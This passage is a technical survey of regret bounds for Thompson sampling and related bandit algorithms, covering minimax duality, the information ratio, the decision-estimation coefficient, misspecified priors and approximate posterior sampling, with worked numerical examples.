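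The regret bounds depend on the *kernel*, the function that sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated. For the squared exponential kernel, which produces very smooth functions, the rate is $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. For Matérn kernels, which have a smoothness parameter $\nu$, the rate in $d$ dimensions is $T^{(2\nu+3d)/(4\nu+2d)}$. In one dimension with $\nu = 2.5$, this is $T^{0.67}$, compared with a minimax rate of $T^{0.58}$. If $d \ge 2\nu$, the bound grows at least linearly in $T$.

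These bounds still depend on the prior. The proof assumes that functions close to the true one have enough prior probability, and this probability plays a role similar to $p$ in the discrete case. It also assumes $\alpha t\epsilon_t^2 < 1$, where $\epsilon_t$ is the rate at which the posterior contracts around the true function. As stated, the two assumptions conflict over long horizons. Together they require the prior to give at least a fixed probability to functions whose total squared error over $t$ observations stays below a constant. Under a Gaussian process prior, that probability falls to zero as $t$ grows. The constant would therefore need to grow with the horizon, which could weaken the rates.

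### Rare failures under the correct prior

Even if the environment really does come from the prior, ordinary Thompson sampling has a weaker high-probability guarantee than UCB. In March 2026, Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, proved this with just two arms. Each arm's mean reward has a standard Gaussian prior, the correlation between the two is 1/2, and the noise has variance 1. They show that

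$$\Pr\big(\text{regret over } T \text{ rounds} \ge T/2\big) \ge \frac{c_1}{T^{17}}$$

for some constant $c_1 > 0$. The probability covers the draw of the environment from the prior as well as the noise and the learner's own sampling, so it is not a statement about one fixed environment.

In this construction, arm 1 has a mean of at least $4\sqrt{\log T}$ and arm 2 is better by at least 1. For 10,000 rounds, the means could be about 12 and 13. If the learner starts with arm 1, it soon learns that arm's mean. Because the correlation is 1/2, it then expects arm 2's mean to be about 6, with a standard deviation of 0.87. A draw above 12 for arm 2 would be about seven standard deviations above that expectation, so the learner will almost certainly stay with arm 1 for the first 5,000 rounds and lose at least 1 in each.

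The guaranteed probability of such a failure is tiny, only $c_1\times10^{-68}$ for 10,000 rounds, and Takeno and Iwazaki say that the result need not mean instability in practice. Its importance is theoretical. UCB rules for Gaussian processes have regret bounds that grow only like a power of $\log(1/\delta)$ as the allowed failure probability $\delta$ shrinks. The lower bound rules this out for ordinary Thompson sampling, because $\log(1/\delta)$ is still small when $\delta$ is $c_1/T^{17}$.

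Takeno and Iwazaki also improve the upper bound. Applying Markov's inequality to the Bayesian regret gives a bound proportional to $1/\delta$. They bound the expected square of the regret instead, which reduces this factor to $1/\sqrt\delta$, apart from a logarithmic factor. A 1% failure probability then multiplies the bound by about 10 instead of 100. The same step sharpens the earlier conversion, because the average regret over any set of environments with prior probability $p$ is at most the root-mean-square regret divided by $\sqrt p$. They conjecture that widening the posterior would restore the logarithmic dependence on $\delta$.

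### Which guarantee to want

Russo and Van Roy studied Bayesian regret to learn how much prior knowledge helps. A company launching a new recommender usually has data from earlier ones, and someone looking for the shortest route knows that routes with fewer segments tend to be faster. A worst-case bound must cover the environments in which this knowledge is misleading, so it can't show the benefit when the knowledge is right. In the earlier example with ten arms, a 99.9% belief that arm 1 is best lowers the information-ratio bound from 339 to 22. For a large enough horizon, no worst-case bound can be nearly that low.

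Protecting against every environment also changes the algorithm. An algorithm that samples from a widened posterior keeps exploring actions that the data and the prior have almost ruled out. If the prior is accurate, that exploration adds regret with no benefit.

Hamidi and Bayati make the opposite case, arguing that in many applications the correct prior and noise distribution are unknown or too hard to sample from. Another party may also influence which actions are available. In their example of two competing marketplaces, the one with more data could use intermediaries to feed the other a misleading set of options. A Bayesian guarantee no longer applies in that situation, but the optimistic algorithm for linear bandits keeps its worst-case bound.

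The usefulness of a Bayesian regret bound depends largely on where the prior came from. If the prior describes a population that the learner will face repeatedly, such as a company's thousands of similar advertising campaigns, the Bayesian average is close to the company's actual average regret, and one bad campaign matters little. If someone chose the prior because its formulas are convenient, the average is over a population that doesn't exist. This is the case for the uniform prior in the route example, where a bound for the fixed environment is more relevant. A bound for the fixed environment is also more relevant to a single high-stakes deployment, even with a carefully chosen prior, because good results in other environments cannot make up for a failure in that one.

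Bayesian analysis can be useful even when the learner's prior is doubtful, because a regret bound that holds for every prior also bounds the worst-case regret of some algorithm.

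## Getting worst-case guarantees from Bayesian analysis

We can treat learning as a game in which the learner picks an algorithm, an opponent picks the environment, and the learner's loss is its regret. If the opponent picks the environment at random, the distribution it uses is a prior. *Minimax duality* is the equation

$$\min_\pi \sup_\theta \mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,\theta) = \sup_\rho \min_\pi \mathrm{BR}_T(\pi,\rho).$$

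On the left, the learner chooses an algorithm first and the opponent responds with the worst environment for it. On the right, the opponent chooses a prior first and the learner responds with the best algorithm for that prior. If for every prior some algorithm has Bayesian regret at most $B$, the right side is at most $B$. The left side is then also at most $B$, so a single algorithm has worst-case regret at most $B$.

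### A two-by-two game

Suppose a learner has to commit to one of two arms for 100 rounds. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.5. Arm 2 succeeds with probability 0.8 in the good case and 0.4 in the bad case.

| Learner's choice | Regret in the good case | Regret in the bad case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Arm 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Arm 2 with probability 3/4, otherwise arm 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

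If the good case has prior probability $p$, the Bayesian regret is $30p$ for arm 1 and $10(1-p)$ for arm 2. The smaller of these is highest at $p = 1/4$, where both are 7.5, so for every prior, one of the two arms has Bayesian regret of at most 7.5. Duality implies that some rule has a worst-case regret of 7.5, and the randomised rule in the last row achieves it.

Duality does not give a way to find that rule. Under the hardest prior, $p = 1/4$, every rule has a Bayesian regret of 7.5, including the rule that always chooses arm 1, which has a worst-case regret of 30. Solving the Bayesian problem for the hardest prior therefore isn't enough to identify a good worst-case algorithm.

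Posterior sampling chooses arm 2 with probability $p$. If $p$ is the correct prior, its Bayesian regret is $40p(1-p)$, which is at most 10 for every $p$. But if the learner always uses $p = 0.01$, its regret in the good case is 29.7. The bound of 10 assumes that the learner changes its prior whenever the opponent does, while a worst-case bound applies to one fixed algorithm. Similarly, Goo and Hong's 2026 theorem for PSRL implies that some algorithm has low worst-case regret, but not that PSRL with a fixed prior does.

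### When duality holds

A randomised algorithm is a probability distribution over deterministic ones. Bayesian regret is linear in both this distribution and the prior, which gives it the structure that minimax theorems need. For infinite sets, these theorems also need some form of compactness and continuity. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, prove that duality holds if the learner has finitely many decisions, rewards are bounded, and each environment has countably many possible outcomes. They expect much weaker conditions to be enough.

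Duality can fail with infinitely many arms. Suppose the arms are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and in environment $n$ an arm gives a reward of 1 if its number is at least $n$ and 0 otherwise. For any known prior, the learner can make its Bayesian regret almost zero by picking an arm with a high enough number. But for any fixed algorithm, the opponent can choose $n$ so large that the learner almost certainly never picks an arm numbered $n$ or higher in $T$ rounds, so the worst-case regret is $T$.

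Duality also applies to *adversarial* bandits, where an opponent can choose different rewards for every round and regret compares the learner with the best single arm over all rounds. Here a prior is a distribution over whole sequences of rewards. *Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio* (Zimmert and Lattimore, 2019) credits Bubeck, Dekel, Koren and Peres with noticing in 2015 that the information-ratio proof does not need the rewards to follow a fixed distribution. The bound $\sqrt{\tfrac12 KT\log K}$ therefore holds for every prior over sequences, and by duality some algorithm achieves it against every sequence.

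### Convex bandits and partial monitoring

In a *convex bandit*, the learner chooses a point in a $d$-dimensional convex set and sees only the loss at that point. The loss is a convex function of the point chosen. For example, a chef might choose the baking temperature and time for a soufflé. In the adversarial version, the loss function can change every round.

The first algorithms, from 2005, had regret of order $T^{3/4}$. In 2015, Bubeck and colleagues used duality to prove that regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$ is possible in one dimension, assuming only that the losses are convex and bounded. Bubeck and Eldan extended the $\sqrt T$ rate to higher dimensions, and in 2020 Lattimore reduced the bound to $d^{2.5}\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Lattimore (2024), in *Bandit Convex Optimisation*, presents the proof in four steps:

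1. Replace the convex set with a finite grid. This adds at most 1 to the regret, and the logarithm of the number of grid points is at most $d\log(1+16dT^2)$.
2. Show that after any history, some distribution over the grid has an information ratio of order $d^4$, up to a logarithm.
3. Apply the information-ratio theorem, which gives a Bayesian regret of order $\sqrt{d^4\cdot d\cdot T}$ for every prior.
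4. Use duality to turn this into a worst-case bound.

The first polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ followed in 2017, with a bound of order $d^{10.5}\sqrt T$. For $d = 10$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that bound falls below $T$ only after $10^{21}$ rounds, while the duality bound does so after $10^5$. In December 2024, the duality bound's rate of $d^{2.5}\sqrt T$ was still the best known, although an explicit algorithm, online Newton step, had matched it up to logarithms. The best known lower bound was of order $d\sqrt T$.

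In *partial monitoring*, the learner sees a signal instead of its loss. For example, a shop sees whether a customer buys at the price it set, but not how much more the customer would have paid. In 2019, Lattimore and Szepesvári used duality to prove $\sqrt T$ bounds for finite *locally observable* games, in which the learner can compare similar actions without taking very different ones. Lattimore and György (2020), in *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio*, give an explicit algorithm for these games, with regret of at most

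$$6\,|\Sigma|\,|\mathcal{A}|^{3/2}\sqrt{T\log|\mathcal{A}|}$$

for $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $|\Sigma|$ signals, excluding some degenerate games. With three actions, two signals and a million rounds, this is about 65,000.

### Turning ratio bounds into algorithms

*Mirror descent* is a family of algorithms with worst-case guarantees and no prior. The learner keeps a distribution $x_t$ over arms, draws an arm from it, and uses the observed loss to estimate the losses of all arms. It then updates the distribution:

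$$x_{t+1} = \arg\min_x \big\{\eta\,\langle x,\hat\ell_t\rangle + D_F(x,x_t)\big\}.$$

Here $\hat\ell_t$ is the vector of estimated losses, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $F$ is a convex function called the *potential*. The *Bregman divergence* $D_F(x,y) = F(x)-F(y)-\langle\nabla F(y),x-y\rangle$ penalises large changes to the distribution.

The standard estimate for the pulled arm is its observed loss divided by the probability of pulling it, and the estimate for every other arm is 0. For example, if the learner pulls an arm with probability 0.2 and its loss is 0.6, the estimate is 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.6. With negative entropy as the potential, this algorithm is *Exp3*, whose regret is at most $\sqrt{2KT\log K}$, twice the information-ratio bound.

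Zimmert and Lattimore explained the resemblance by replacing the mirror-descent update with Bayes' rule, so that $x_t$ becomes the posterior distribution of the best arm. For $K$ arms, this gives Thompson sampling, whose Bayesian regret satisfies the same bound as mirror descent. The usual analysis of mirror descent therefore also bounds the information ratio.

The factor of two comes from the loss estimates. Subtracting 1/2 from the loss before dividing by the probability of choosing the arm, then adding it back, reduces the estimates' worst-case variance by a factor of four and halves the main term of the regret bound. In simulations with five arms, one with a mean loss of 0.45 and the others with 0.55, this change roughly halved the regret of INF, a mirror-descent algorithm.

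Lattimore and György proved the more useful direction, that a bound on the information ratio yields an algorithm with a worst-case regret guarantee. Their method, *exploration by optimisation*, applies duality to each round separately. The learner jointly chooses an action distribution and a loss estimator to minimise that round's largest possible contribution to the regret bound.

By duality, this contribution is no larger than it would be if the learner knew a prior for the round. With a known prior, expected regret $r$ and information gain $g$, the contribution is at most $r - g/\eta$. If the information ratio is at most $G$, then

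$$r - \frac g\eta \le \sqrt{Gg} - \frac g\eta \le \frac{\eta G}{4}.$$

Let $\mathrm{diam}(F)$ be the difference between the largest and smallest values of $F$. Over $T$ rounds, the regret is at most $\mathrm{diam}(F)/\eta + \eta GT/4$, plus a small optimisation error. The best $\eta$ gives $\sqrt{G\,\mathrm{diam}(F)\,T}$, which matches the Bayesian bound.

The remaining difficulty is computation. Standard software can solve each round's problem for a finite partial monitoring game, but the problem can have infinitely many variables when there are infinitely many possible signals. For convex bandits, Lattimore knows of no efficient way to solve it.

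### Replacing entropy to remove the logarithm

The choice of potential also determines how we measure information. Let $q_t$ be the vector of posterior probabilities that each arm is best, and define the information gain as

$$g_t^F = \mathbb{E}[D_F(q_{t+1},q_t)\mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}[F(q_{t+1})\mid h_t] - F(q_t).$$

The two expressions are equal because $q_{t+1}$ has mean $q_t$ given the history. Over all rounds, the gains add up to at most $\mathrm{diam}(F)$. If $F$ is negative entropy, $g_t^F$ is the usual information gain and $\mathrm{diam}(F) = \log K$.

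To remove the logarithm, we can use the *1/2-Tsallis* potential $F(q) = -2\sum_a\sqrt{q_a}$. Its diameter is at most $2\sqrt K$, and its divergence is

$$D_F(p,q) = \sum_a \frac{(\sqrt{p_a}-\sqrt{q_a})^2}{\sqrt{q_a}}.$$

We now show that Thompson sampling's ratio under this potential is at most $\sqrt K$. Let $p_a$ be the updated probability that arm $a$ is best after the learner pulls arm $a$ and sees its reward $R$, and let $d_a = \mathbb{E}[(\sqrt{p_a}-\sqrt{q_a})^2]$. The contribution of arm $a$ to the expected regret is

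$$q_a\delta_{a|a} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_a-q_a)(R-\tfrac12)\big] \le \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|p_a-q_a| \le \sqrt{q_a d_a}.$$

The last step factors $p_a - q_a$ as $(\sqrt{p_a}-\sqrt{q_a})(\sqrt{p_a}+\sqrt{q_a})$ and uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Adding up the arms and applying Cauchy–Schwarz again gives

$$r_t^2 \le \Big(\sum_a\sqrt{q_a}\Big)\Big(\sum_a\sqrt{q_a}\,d_a\Big) \le \sqrt K\,g_t^F.$$

The regret bound is therefore $\sqrt{\sqrt K\cdot2\sqrt K\cdot T} = \sqrt{2KT}$, which has no logarithmic factor. It is about ten times smaller than Bubeck and Liu's $14\sqrt{KT}$, and it is smaller than the entropy bound for a uniform prior if there are at least 55 arms.

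The entropy bound can still be better when the prior is informative. In the earlier ten-arm example with a 99.9% belief that arm 1 is best, the entropy bound is 22, while the Tsallis bound is about 77 even with the exact starting value of $F$ instead of the diameter.

Lattimore and György also found an explicit formula for the loss estimates that gives mirror descent a worst-case regret of at most $\sqrt{2KT}$. Zimmert and Lattimore's earlier bound had an additional $48K$ term. With $K = 10$ arms and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, the new bound is 447 and the earlier one is 927. The new algorithm is efficient and does not need a prior.

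### The decision-estimation coefficient

Another approach replaces the prior with an estimate of the environment. Foster, Kakade and colleagues measure the difficulty of a class $\Theta$ of environments by the *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC). For a reference model $\bar\theta$, it is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\Theta,\bar\theta) = \min_\pi\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\mu^*(\theta)-\mu_a(\theta) - \gamma\,D_H^2\big(P_\theta(a),P_{\bar\theta}(a)\big)\Big].$$

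Here $P_\theta(a)$ is the distribution of what the learner observes after action $a$, and $D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_y(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)})^2$ is the squared *Hellinger distance*. The DEC is small if the learner has an action distribution that, in every environment, either has low regret or would reveal that the reference model is wrong. The number $\gamma$ sets how much regret the learner accepts in exchange for information.

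In the earlier example, arm 1 succeeds with probability 1/2 and arm 2 with probability 3/4 or 1/4. If the learner's estimate for arm 2 is 1/4, a greedy learner would never try it. With $\gamma = 10$, the minimising distribution pulls arm 2 with probability 0.079, and the DEC is 0.020. With $\gamma = 100$, the probability falls to 0.009. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* emphasises that the DEC determines how much to explore as well as how hard the problem is.

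The *Estimation-to-Decisions* algorithm estimates the environment from past data and then uses the distribution that achieves the minimum for that estimate. In each round, expected regret is at most the DEC plus $\gamma$ times the squared estimation error, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \le T\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma + \gamma\,\mathrm{Est}_T,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ is the largest value over the estimates that the learner might use and $\mathrm{Est}_T$ is the total squared estimation error. For a finite class, $\mathrm{Est}_T$ can be of order $\log|\Theta|$. For $K$ arms, the DEC is of order $K/\gamma$, and the best $\gamma$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Est}_T}$.

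*On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2022) connects the DEC to the information ratio. It replaces the ratio with a difference, expected regret minus $\gamma$ times information gain. The opponent first chooses a prior to maximise this difference, and the learner then chooses an action distribution to minimise it. If information gain is the squared Hellinger distance between the prior and posterior of the best action, the resulting value equals the DEC of the convex hull of $\Theta$ (the set of all mixtures of environments in $\Theta$), up to a factor of four in $\gamma$.

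An adversary can draw a new environment at random every round, which the learner cannot distinguish from one fixed mixture of environments, so the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) must account for mixtures. For ordinary, linear and convex bandits, the mixtures already belong to the class, so adversarial rewards don't increase the DEC. For finite MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, including mixtures raises the DEC from a polynomial divided by $\gamma$ to at least order $A^{\min(S,H)}$. One version of the information ratio has the same value with or without the mixtures, so it cannot distinguish learnable fixed MDPs from intractable adversarial ones. Alignment researchers have since adapted the DEC to credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions.

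The DEC also gives lower bounds on the regret of every algorithm, but these don't always match the upper bounds. For linear bandits with $d$ features, the lower bound from the DEC is $\sqrt{dT}$, while the true rate is $d\sqrt T$. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) attributes such gaps to the difficulty of estimating the environment, which the DEC lower bounds don't account for.

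*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) narrows other gaps between the bounds but does not remove the estimation term. It uses a *constrained* DEC, which considers only environments close to the reference model instead of subtracting a penalty for distance. *Tight Bounds for γ-Regret via the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Glasgow and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a similar definition for bandits with Gaussian noise and removes a factor of $\log T$ from the lower bound.

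### Beliefs chosen by the algorithm

Yunbei Xu and Assaf Zeevi returned to Bayesian updating in 2023, in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*. Their learner creates a new prior every round, which they call an *algorithmic belief*, and makes no assumption that it is correct. The learner keeps a distribution $q_t$ over which action is best and repeats these steps:

1. Choose an action distribution $\pi_t$.
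2. Find the belief $\nu_t$, a joint distribution over environments and best actions, that maximises
$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mu_{A^*}-\mu_{A_t}-\frac1\eta\log\frac{\nu_t(A^*\mid A_t,R_t)}{q_t(A^*)}\Big].$$
3. Draw $A_t$ from $\pi_t$ and observe $R_t$.
4. Set $q_{t+1}$ to the posterior distribution of the best action under $\nu_t$.

The belief in step 2 is the one under which the learner would have high regret and learn little. Let $V_t$ be the maximum in that step. Because $\nu_t$ achieves the maximum, every environment and every fixed action $a^*$ satisfy

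$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{a^*}-\mu_{A_t}] \le V_t + \frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{q_{t+1}(a^*)}{q_t(a^*)}\Big].$$

When we sum over rounds, the logarithms cancel, leaving at most $\log K/\eta$ if $q_1$ is uniform over $K$ actions. The regret is therefore at most $\log K/\eta + \sum_{t=1}^T V_t$, even if the rewards are adversarial. If the learner chooses $\pi_t$ to minimise $V_t$, duality and the ratio bound of $K/2$ give $V_t \le \eta K/8$. With the best $\eta$, the worst-case regret is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12KT\log K}$, the same as the Bayesian bound.

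In 2025, Alexander Terenin and Jeffrey Negrea instead analysed Thompson sampling with one fixed prior over an adversary's future actions. In their setting, the learner sees the rewards of all actions after each round. Before each decision, it simulates the remaining rounds from its prior, adds the simulated rewards to the real totals so far, and takes the action with the highest sum.

For example, suppose that under the learner's prior, the rewards are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and action 1 is ahead by 10. The learner takes action 2 with probability 0.24 if 100 rounds remain, but with probability 0.013 if 10 remain. It explores less near the end because the simulated future is less likely to overturn the lead.

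The actual adversary need not follow this prior. Terenin and Negrea split the regret into the amount the learner expects under its prior and an *excess regret* that depends on how the adversary behaves. With suitable priors, they bound both parts and recover the optimal rate of $\sqrt{T\log K}$ for $K$ actions. They also use a Gaussian process prior to bound regret when the actions fill a $d$-dimensional cube and rewards change gradually across it.

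## Using a wrong prior or an approximate posterior

The Bayesian regret bounds for Thompson sampling assume that the learner samples from the true posterior. In practice, the prior is often a guess, and for models such as neural networks the learner can only approximate the posterior. In both cases probability matching fails, so the proofs need an extra term.

### The extra term

Let $q_a$ be the true posterior probability that arm $a$ is best, given the learner's actual history, and let $\pi_a$ be the probability that the learner pulls arm $a$. If these differ, the confidence-set decomposition becomes

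$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{A^*} - \mu_{A_t}] = \mathbb{E}[\mu_{A^*} - U_t(A^*)] + \mathbb{E}[U_t(A_t) - \mu_{A_t}] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a (q_a - \pi_a)\,U_t(a)\Big].$$

If the upper bounds lie between 0 and 1, the last term is at most the average *total-variation distance* between $q$ and $\pi$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $q$ and $\pi$ give to the same set of arms.

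Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, derive the corresponding term for the information ratio. They split the regret of a round into $\sum_a\sqrt{\pi_a q_a}\,\delta_{a|a}$, which the information gain still limits, and a remainder that depends on the Hellinger distance $D_H$ between $q$ and $\pi$. Their theorem is for linear-Gaussian bandits. For $K$ arms with rewards between 0 and 1, the same steps give

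$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 K\,\mathbb{H}(A^*)\,T} + \sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}[D_H(q_t,\pi_t)].$$

In the earlier example with one known arm, the greedy learner always pulls arm 1, so $\pi = (1, 0)$ while $q = (0.75, 0.25)$. If each arm's upper bound is its highest possible mean (1/2 for arm 1 and 3/4 for arm 2), the first two terms of the confidence-set decomposition are zero. The third is $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$, the learner's entire regret per round. In the information-ratio split, all of this regret is also in the remainder. The error never shrinks, because the learner collects no data that could change $q$.

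A constant error can add regret proportional to $T$. These bounds keep their $\sqrt T$ rate only if the error falls about as fast as $1/\sqrt t$.

### A wrong prior over the right hypotheses

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the right one. If the two priors are at total-variation distance $\epsilon$, the expected total rewards differ by at most

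$$2T^2\epsilon B,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference between two arms' mean rewards.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that the average distance between the two posteriors is at most $2\epsilon$, although they can be far apart after an unusual history. In each round, the two learners' action probabilities therefore differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average. Over $T$ rounds, we can pair up the learners' random choices so that their histories differ with probability at most $2T\epsilon$. If the histories differ, the loss is at most $BT$, so the expected loss is at most $2\epsilon BT^2$. The bound grows with $T^2$ because the learners can diverge in any of the $T$ rounds, and one divergence can affect every later round.

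For a horizon of $T = 100$ and $B = 1$, the bound is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$. It limits the loss to 2 when $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and to 20 when $\epsilon = 0.001$. At $\epsilon = 0.005$ it reaches 100, the most any learner could lose, so it is uninformative from there on. In general, this happens once $\epsilon \ge 1/(2T)$.

No proof can improve the bound by more than a constant factor for all priors, but the lower bound needs many more arms than rounds. Small problems can be far more forgiving. In the example with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in an unknown order, suppose the two cases are equally common but the learner favours case 1:

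| Learner's prior probability of case 1 | Distance from the true prior | Average regret, unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 7.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.499 | 9.8 |

The bound is vacuous in the last three rows at a horizon of 100, but the extra regret is small because the data correct the prior. Each further factor of ten in the odds against case 2 takes about 28 more rounds to overturn, and this delay occurs only when case 2 is true.

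For long horizons and few arms, we can combine the limit of $2\epsilon$ on the average distance with the confidence-set decomposition. The Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling with a wrong prior is then at most

$$2K + 1 + 4\sqrt{KT\log T} + 2\epsilon T.$$

With 10 arms, 10,000 rounds, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $B = 1$, the new bound is about 4,060, whereas $2T^2\epsilon B$ is two million. With only 100 rounds, the new bound is vacuous even if the prior is perfect.

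The result of Simchowitz and colleagues extends to rules that choose an action from $n$ posterior samples, with an extra factor of $n$. It does not cover every Bayesian rule, such as one that pulls a certain arm whenever that arm's prior probability of being best is above zero. Changing that probability from zero to one in a billion would change every action.

A learner can estimate its prior from earlier tasks, but it needs many of them to reach the accuracy this bound requires. For independent Beta priors, the guarantee proved by Simchowitz and colleagues requires a number of tasks proportional to $K^2\log K/\epsilon^2$. With 10 arms and $\epsilon = 0.005$, the factor $K^2/\epsilon^2$ alone is four million.

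### A hypothesis set without the truth

Thompson sampling can recover from a wrong prior if the prior gives the true environment some probability. If that probability is zero, no amount of data can raise it, and the algorithm keeps acting on false models.

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what happens with two arms and two models. What matters is the *drift* of each arm, the average change in the log-odds of model 1 against model 2 when the learner pulls that arm. If rewards have Gaussian noise of variance 1, arm $i$ has true mean $g_i$, and the models predict means of $\nu_i$ and $\gamma_i$, the drift is

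$$\Delta_i = (\nu_i - \gamma_i)\Big(g_i - \frac{\nu_i+\gamma_i}{2}\Big).$$

It is positive if model 1's prediction for that arm is closer to the truth.

If both models recommend the same arm, the learner pulls it forever, whether or not it is the better one. The other cases are more interesting. Suppose model 1 predicts mean rewards of 1 and 0 for the two arms, and model 2 predicts 0 and 1. Three possible truths lead to three different outcomes:

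| True means | Drift of arm 1 | Drift of arm 2 | Long-run belief | Long-run regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Settles on model 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Settles on either model, by chance | 0 or 0.1 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | Cycles forever | 0.05 |

In the second row, pulling each arm produces evidence for the model under which that arm is best. Chance in the early rounds determines which model the posterior settles on, and the learner then keeps pulling that model's arm.

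In the third row, each model loses probability when the learner pulls the arm that is best under that model. Arm 1 is best under model 1, but its average reward of 0.4 is closer to model 2's prediction of 0. As model 2 gains probability, the learner pulls arm 2 more often. Arm 2's average reward of 0.2 is closer to model 1's prediction of 0, so the learner shifts back toward arm 1. Dai and colleagues prove that the distribution of beliefs converges, although the belief itself keeps fluctuating.

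The long-run share of pulls follows from the drifts. The log-odds have no overall trend, so if $\alpha$ is the share of arm 1,

$$\alpha\Delta_1 + (1-\alpha)\Delta_2 = 0.$$

Here $\alpha = 0.75$. The learner pulls the worse arm a quarter of the time and loses 0.2 each time, so its regret is 50 over 1,000 rounds and keeps growing. The information-ratio proof fails because it assumes that data reduce the entropy of the posterior on average. This assumption holds when one of the learner's models generates the data, but not here.

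Dai and colleagues list zero regret whenever the same model fits both arms better, but this holds only if that model recommends the better arm. Suppose model 1 predicts mean rewards of 0.6 and 0 for arms 1 and 2, model 2 predicts 0 and 1, and the true means are 0.35 and 0.45. Model 1 is closer on both arms, so the learner settles on it and pulls arm 1 forever, incurring regret of 0.1 per round.

The paper's main application is a firm that learns about demand. Suppose sales at price $p$ average $15 - 2p$, but the firm's two models predict $12 - p$ and $8 - p$. Both underestimate how much a higher price reduces sales. The best price under the first model is 6. Sales at that price average 3, which is closer to the second model's prediction of 2 than to the first's 6. The best price under the second model is 4. Sales at that price average 7, which is closer to the first model's prediction of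 8 than to the second's 4. The firm therefore switches between the two prices indefinitely, although average revenue is 28 at a price of 4 and only 18 at a price of 6. If the firm overestimated customers' sensitivity to price, it would eventually settle on one price.

With more models, the posterior can eliminate some and keep cycling among the rest. Dai and colleagues argue that cycling among all of them becomes less likely as the number of models grows. Some alignment proposals replace the prior with credal sets to handle missing hypotheses.

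### How small an approximation error must be

*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) proves with two constructions that a small but constant error in the sampling distribution can cause linear regret, even with the right prior and hypotheses.

In the over-exploring construction, the sampler moves a little probability from the best arm to the other arm in every round. It can pull the wrong arm about 1% of the time even when the KL divergence of the true posterior from its approximation stays at or below 0.01. With a gap of 0.2 between the arms, this adds about 20 to the regret over 10,000 rounds, and the regret keeps growing.

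In the under-exploring construction, the sampler never pulls the unknown arm, like the greedy learner with one known arm. If the unknown arm has a 1% chance of being better, the KL divergence of the approximation from the true posterior is only $\log(1/0.99) \approx 0.01$. The divergence stays at this value because pulling the known arm reveals nothing about the unknown one.

Occasional random pulls correct the under-exploration. If the learner picks a random arm with probability $1/t$ in round $t$, it pulls every arm infinitely often, and the true posterior concentrates on the best arm under mild conditions. An approximation with a bounded divergence from the posterior must then concentrate there too. Random pulls do not help the over-exploring sampler, which already has enough data but samples poorly from the resulting posterior.

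The two constructions use the KL divergence in opposite orders, and each makes the divergence in the other order infinite, at least in the limit. This suggests controlling both kinds of error at once. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) does this with *α-divergences*, a family that includes both orders. Bounding only one member of the family is not enough, but the paper proves that bounding two suitable members preserves the $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ worst-case rate of linear Thompson sampling, up to logarithms and with a larger constant.

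### Ensembles, variational methods and Langevin sampling

**Ensembles.** The learner keeps $M$ models, each fitted to its own randomly perturbed copy of the data, and acts on one chosen at random. Lu and Van Roy's original regret proof for this method had a flaw. It evaluated Thompson sampling's choices on the ensemble's histories and treated the result as Thompson sampling's own regret. Qin and colleagues gave the first correct proof for linear-Gaussian bandits, with an extra term of

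$$cT\sqrt{\frac{K\log(6TM)}{M}},$$

where $c$ is at least 2 if the noise has variance 1. With 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and 30 models, this is at least 43,800, although Qin and colleagues report that ensembles of that size work well in many applications.

*Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) removes the dependence on the number of actions. With $d$ features and enlarged perturbations, about $d\log T$ models are enough to match the worst-case rate of widened Thompson sampling. The constants are still large, and the theorem requires about 276,000 models for 10 features, 10,000 rounds and a confidence parameter of 0.01.

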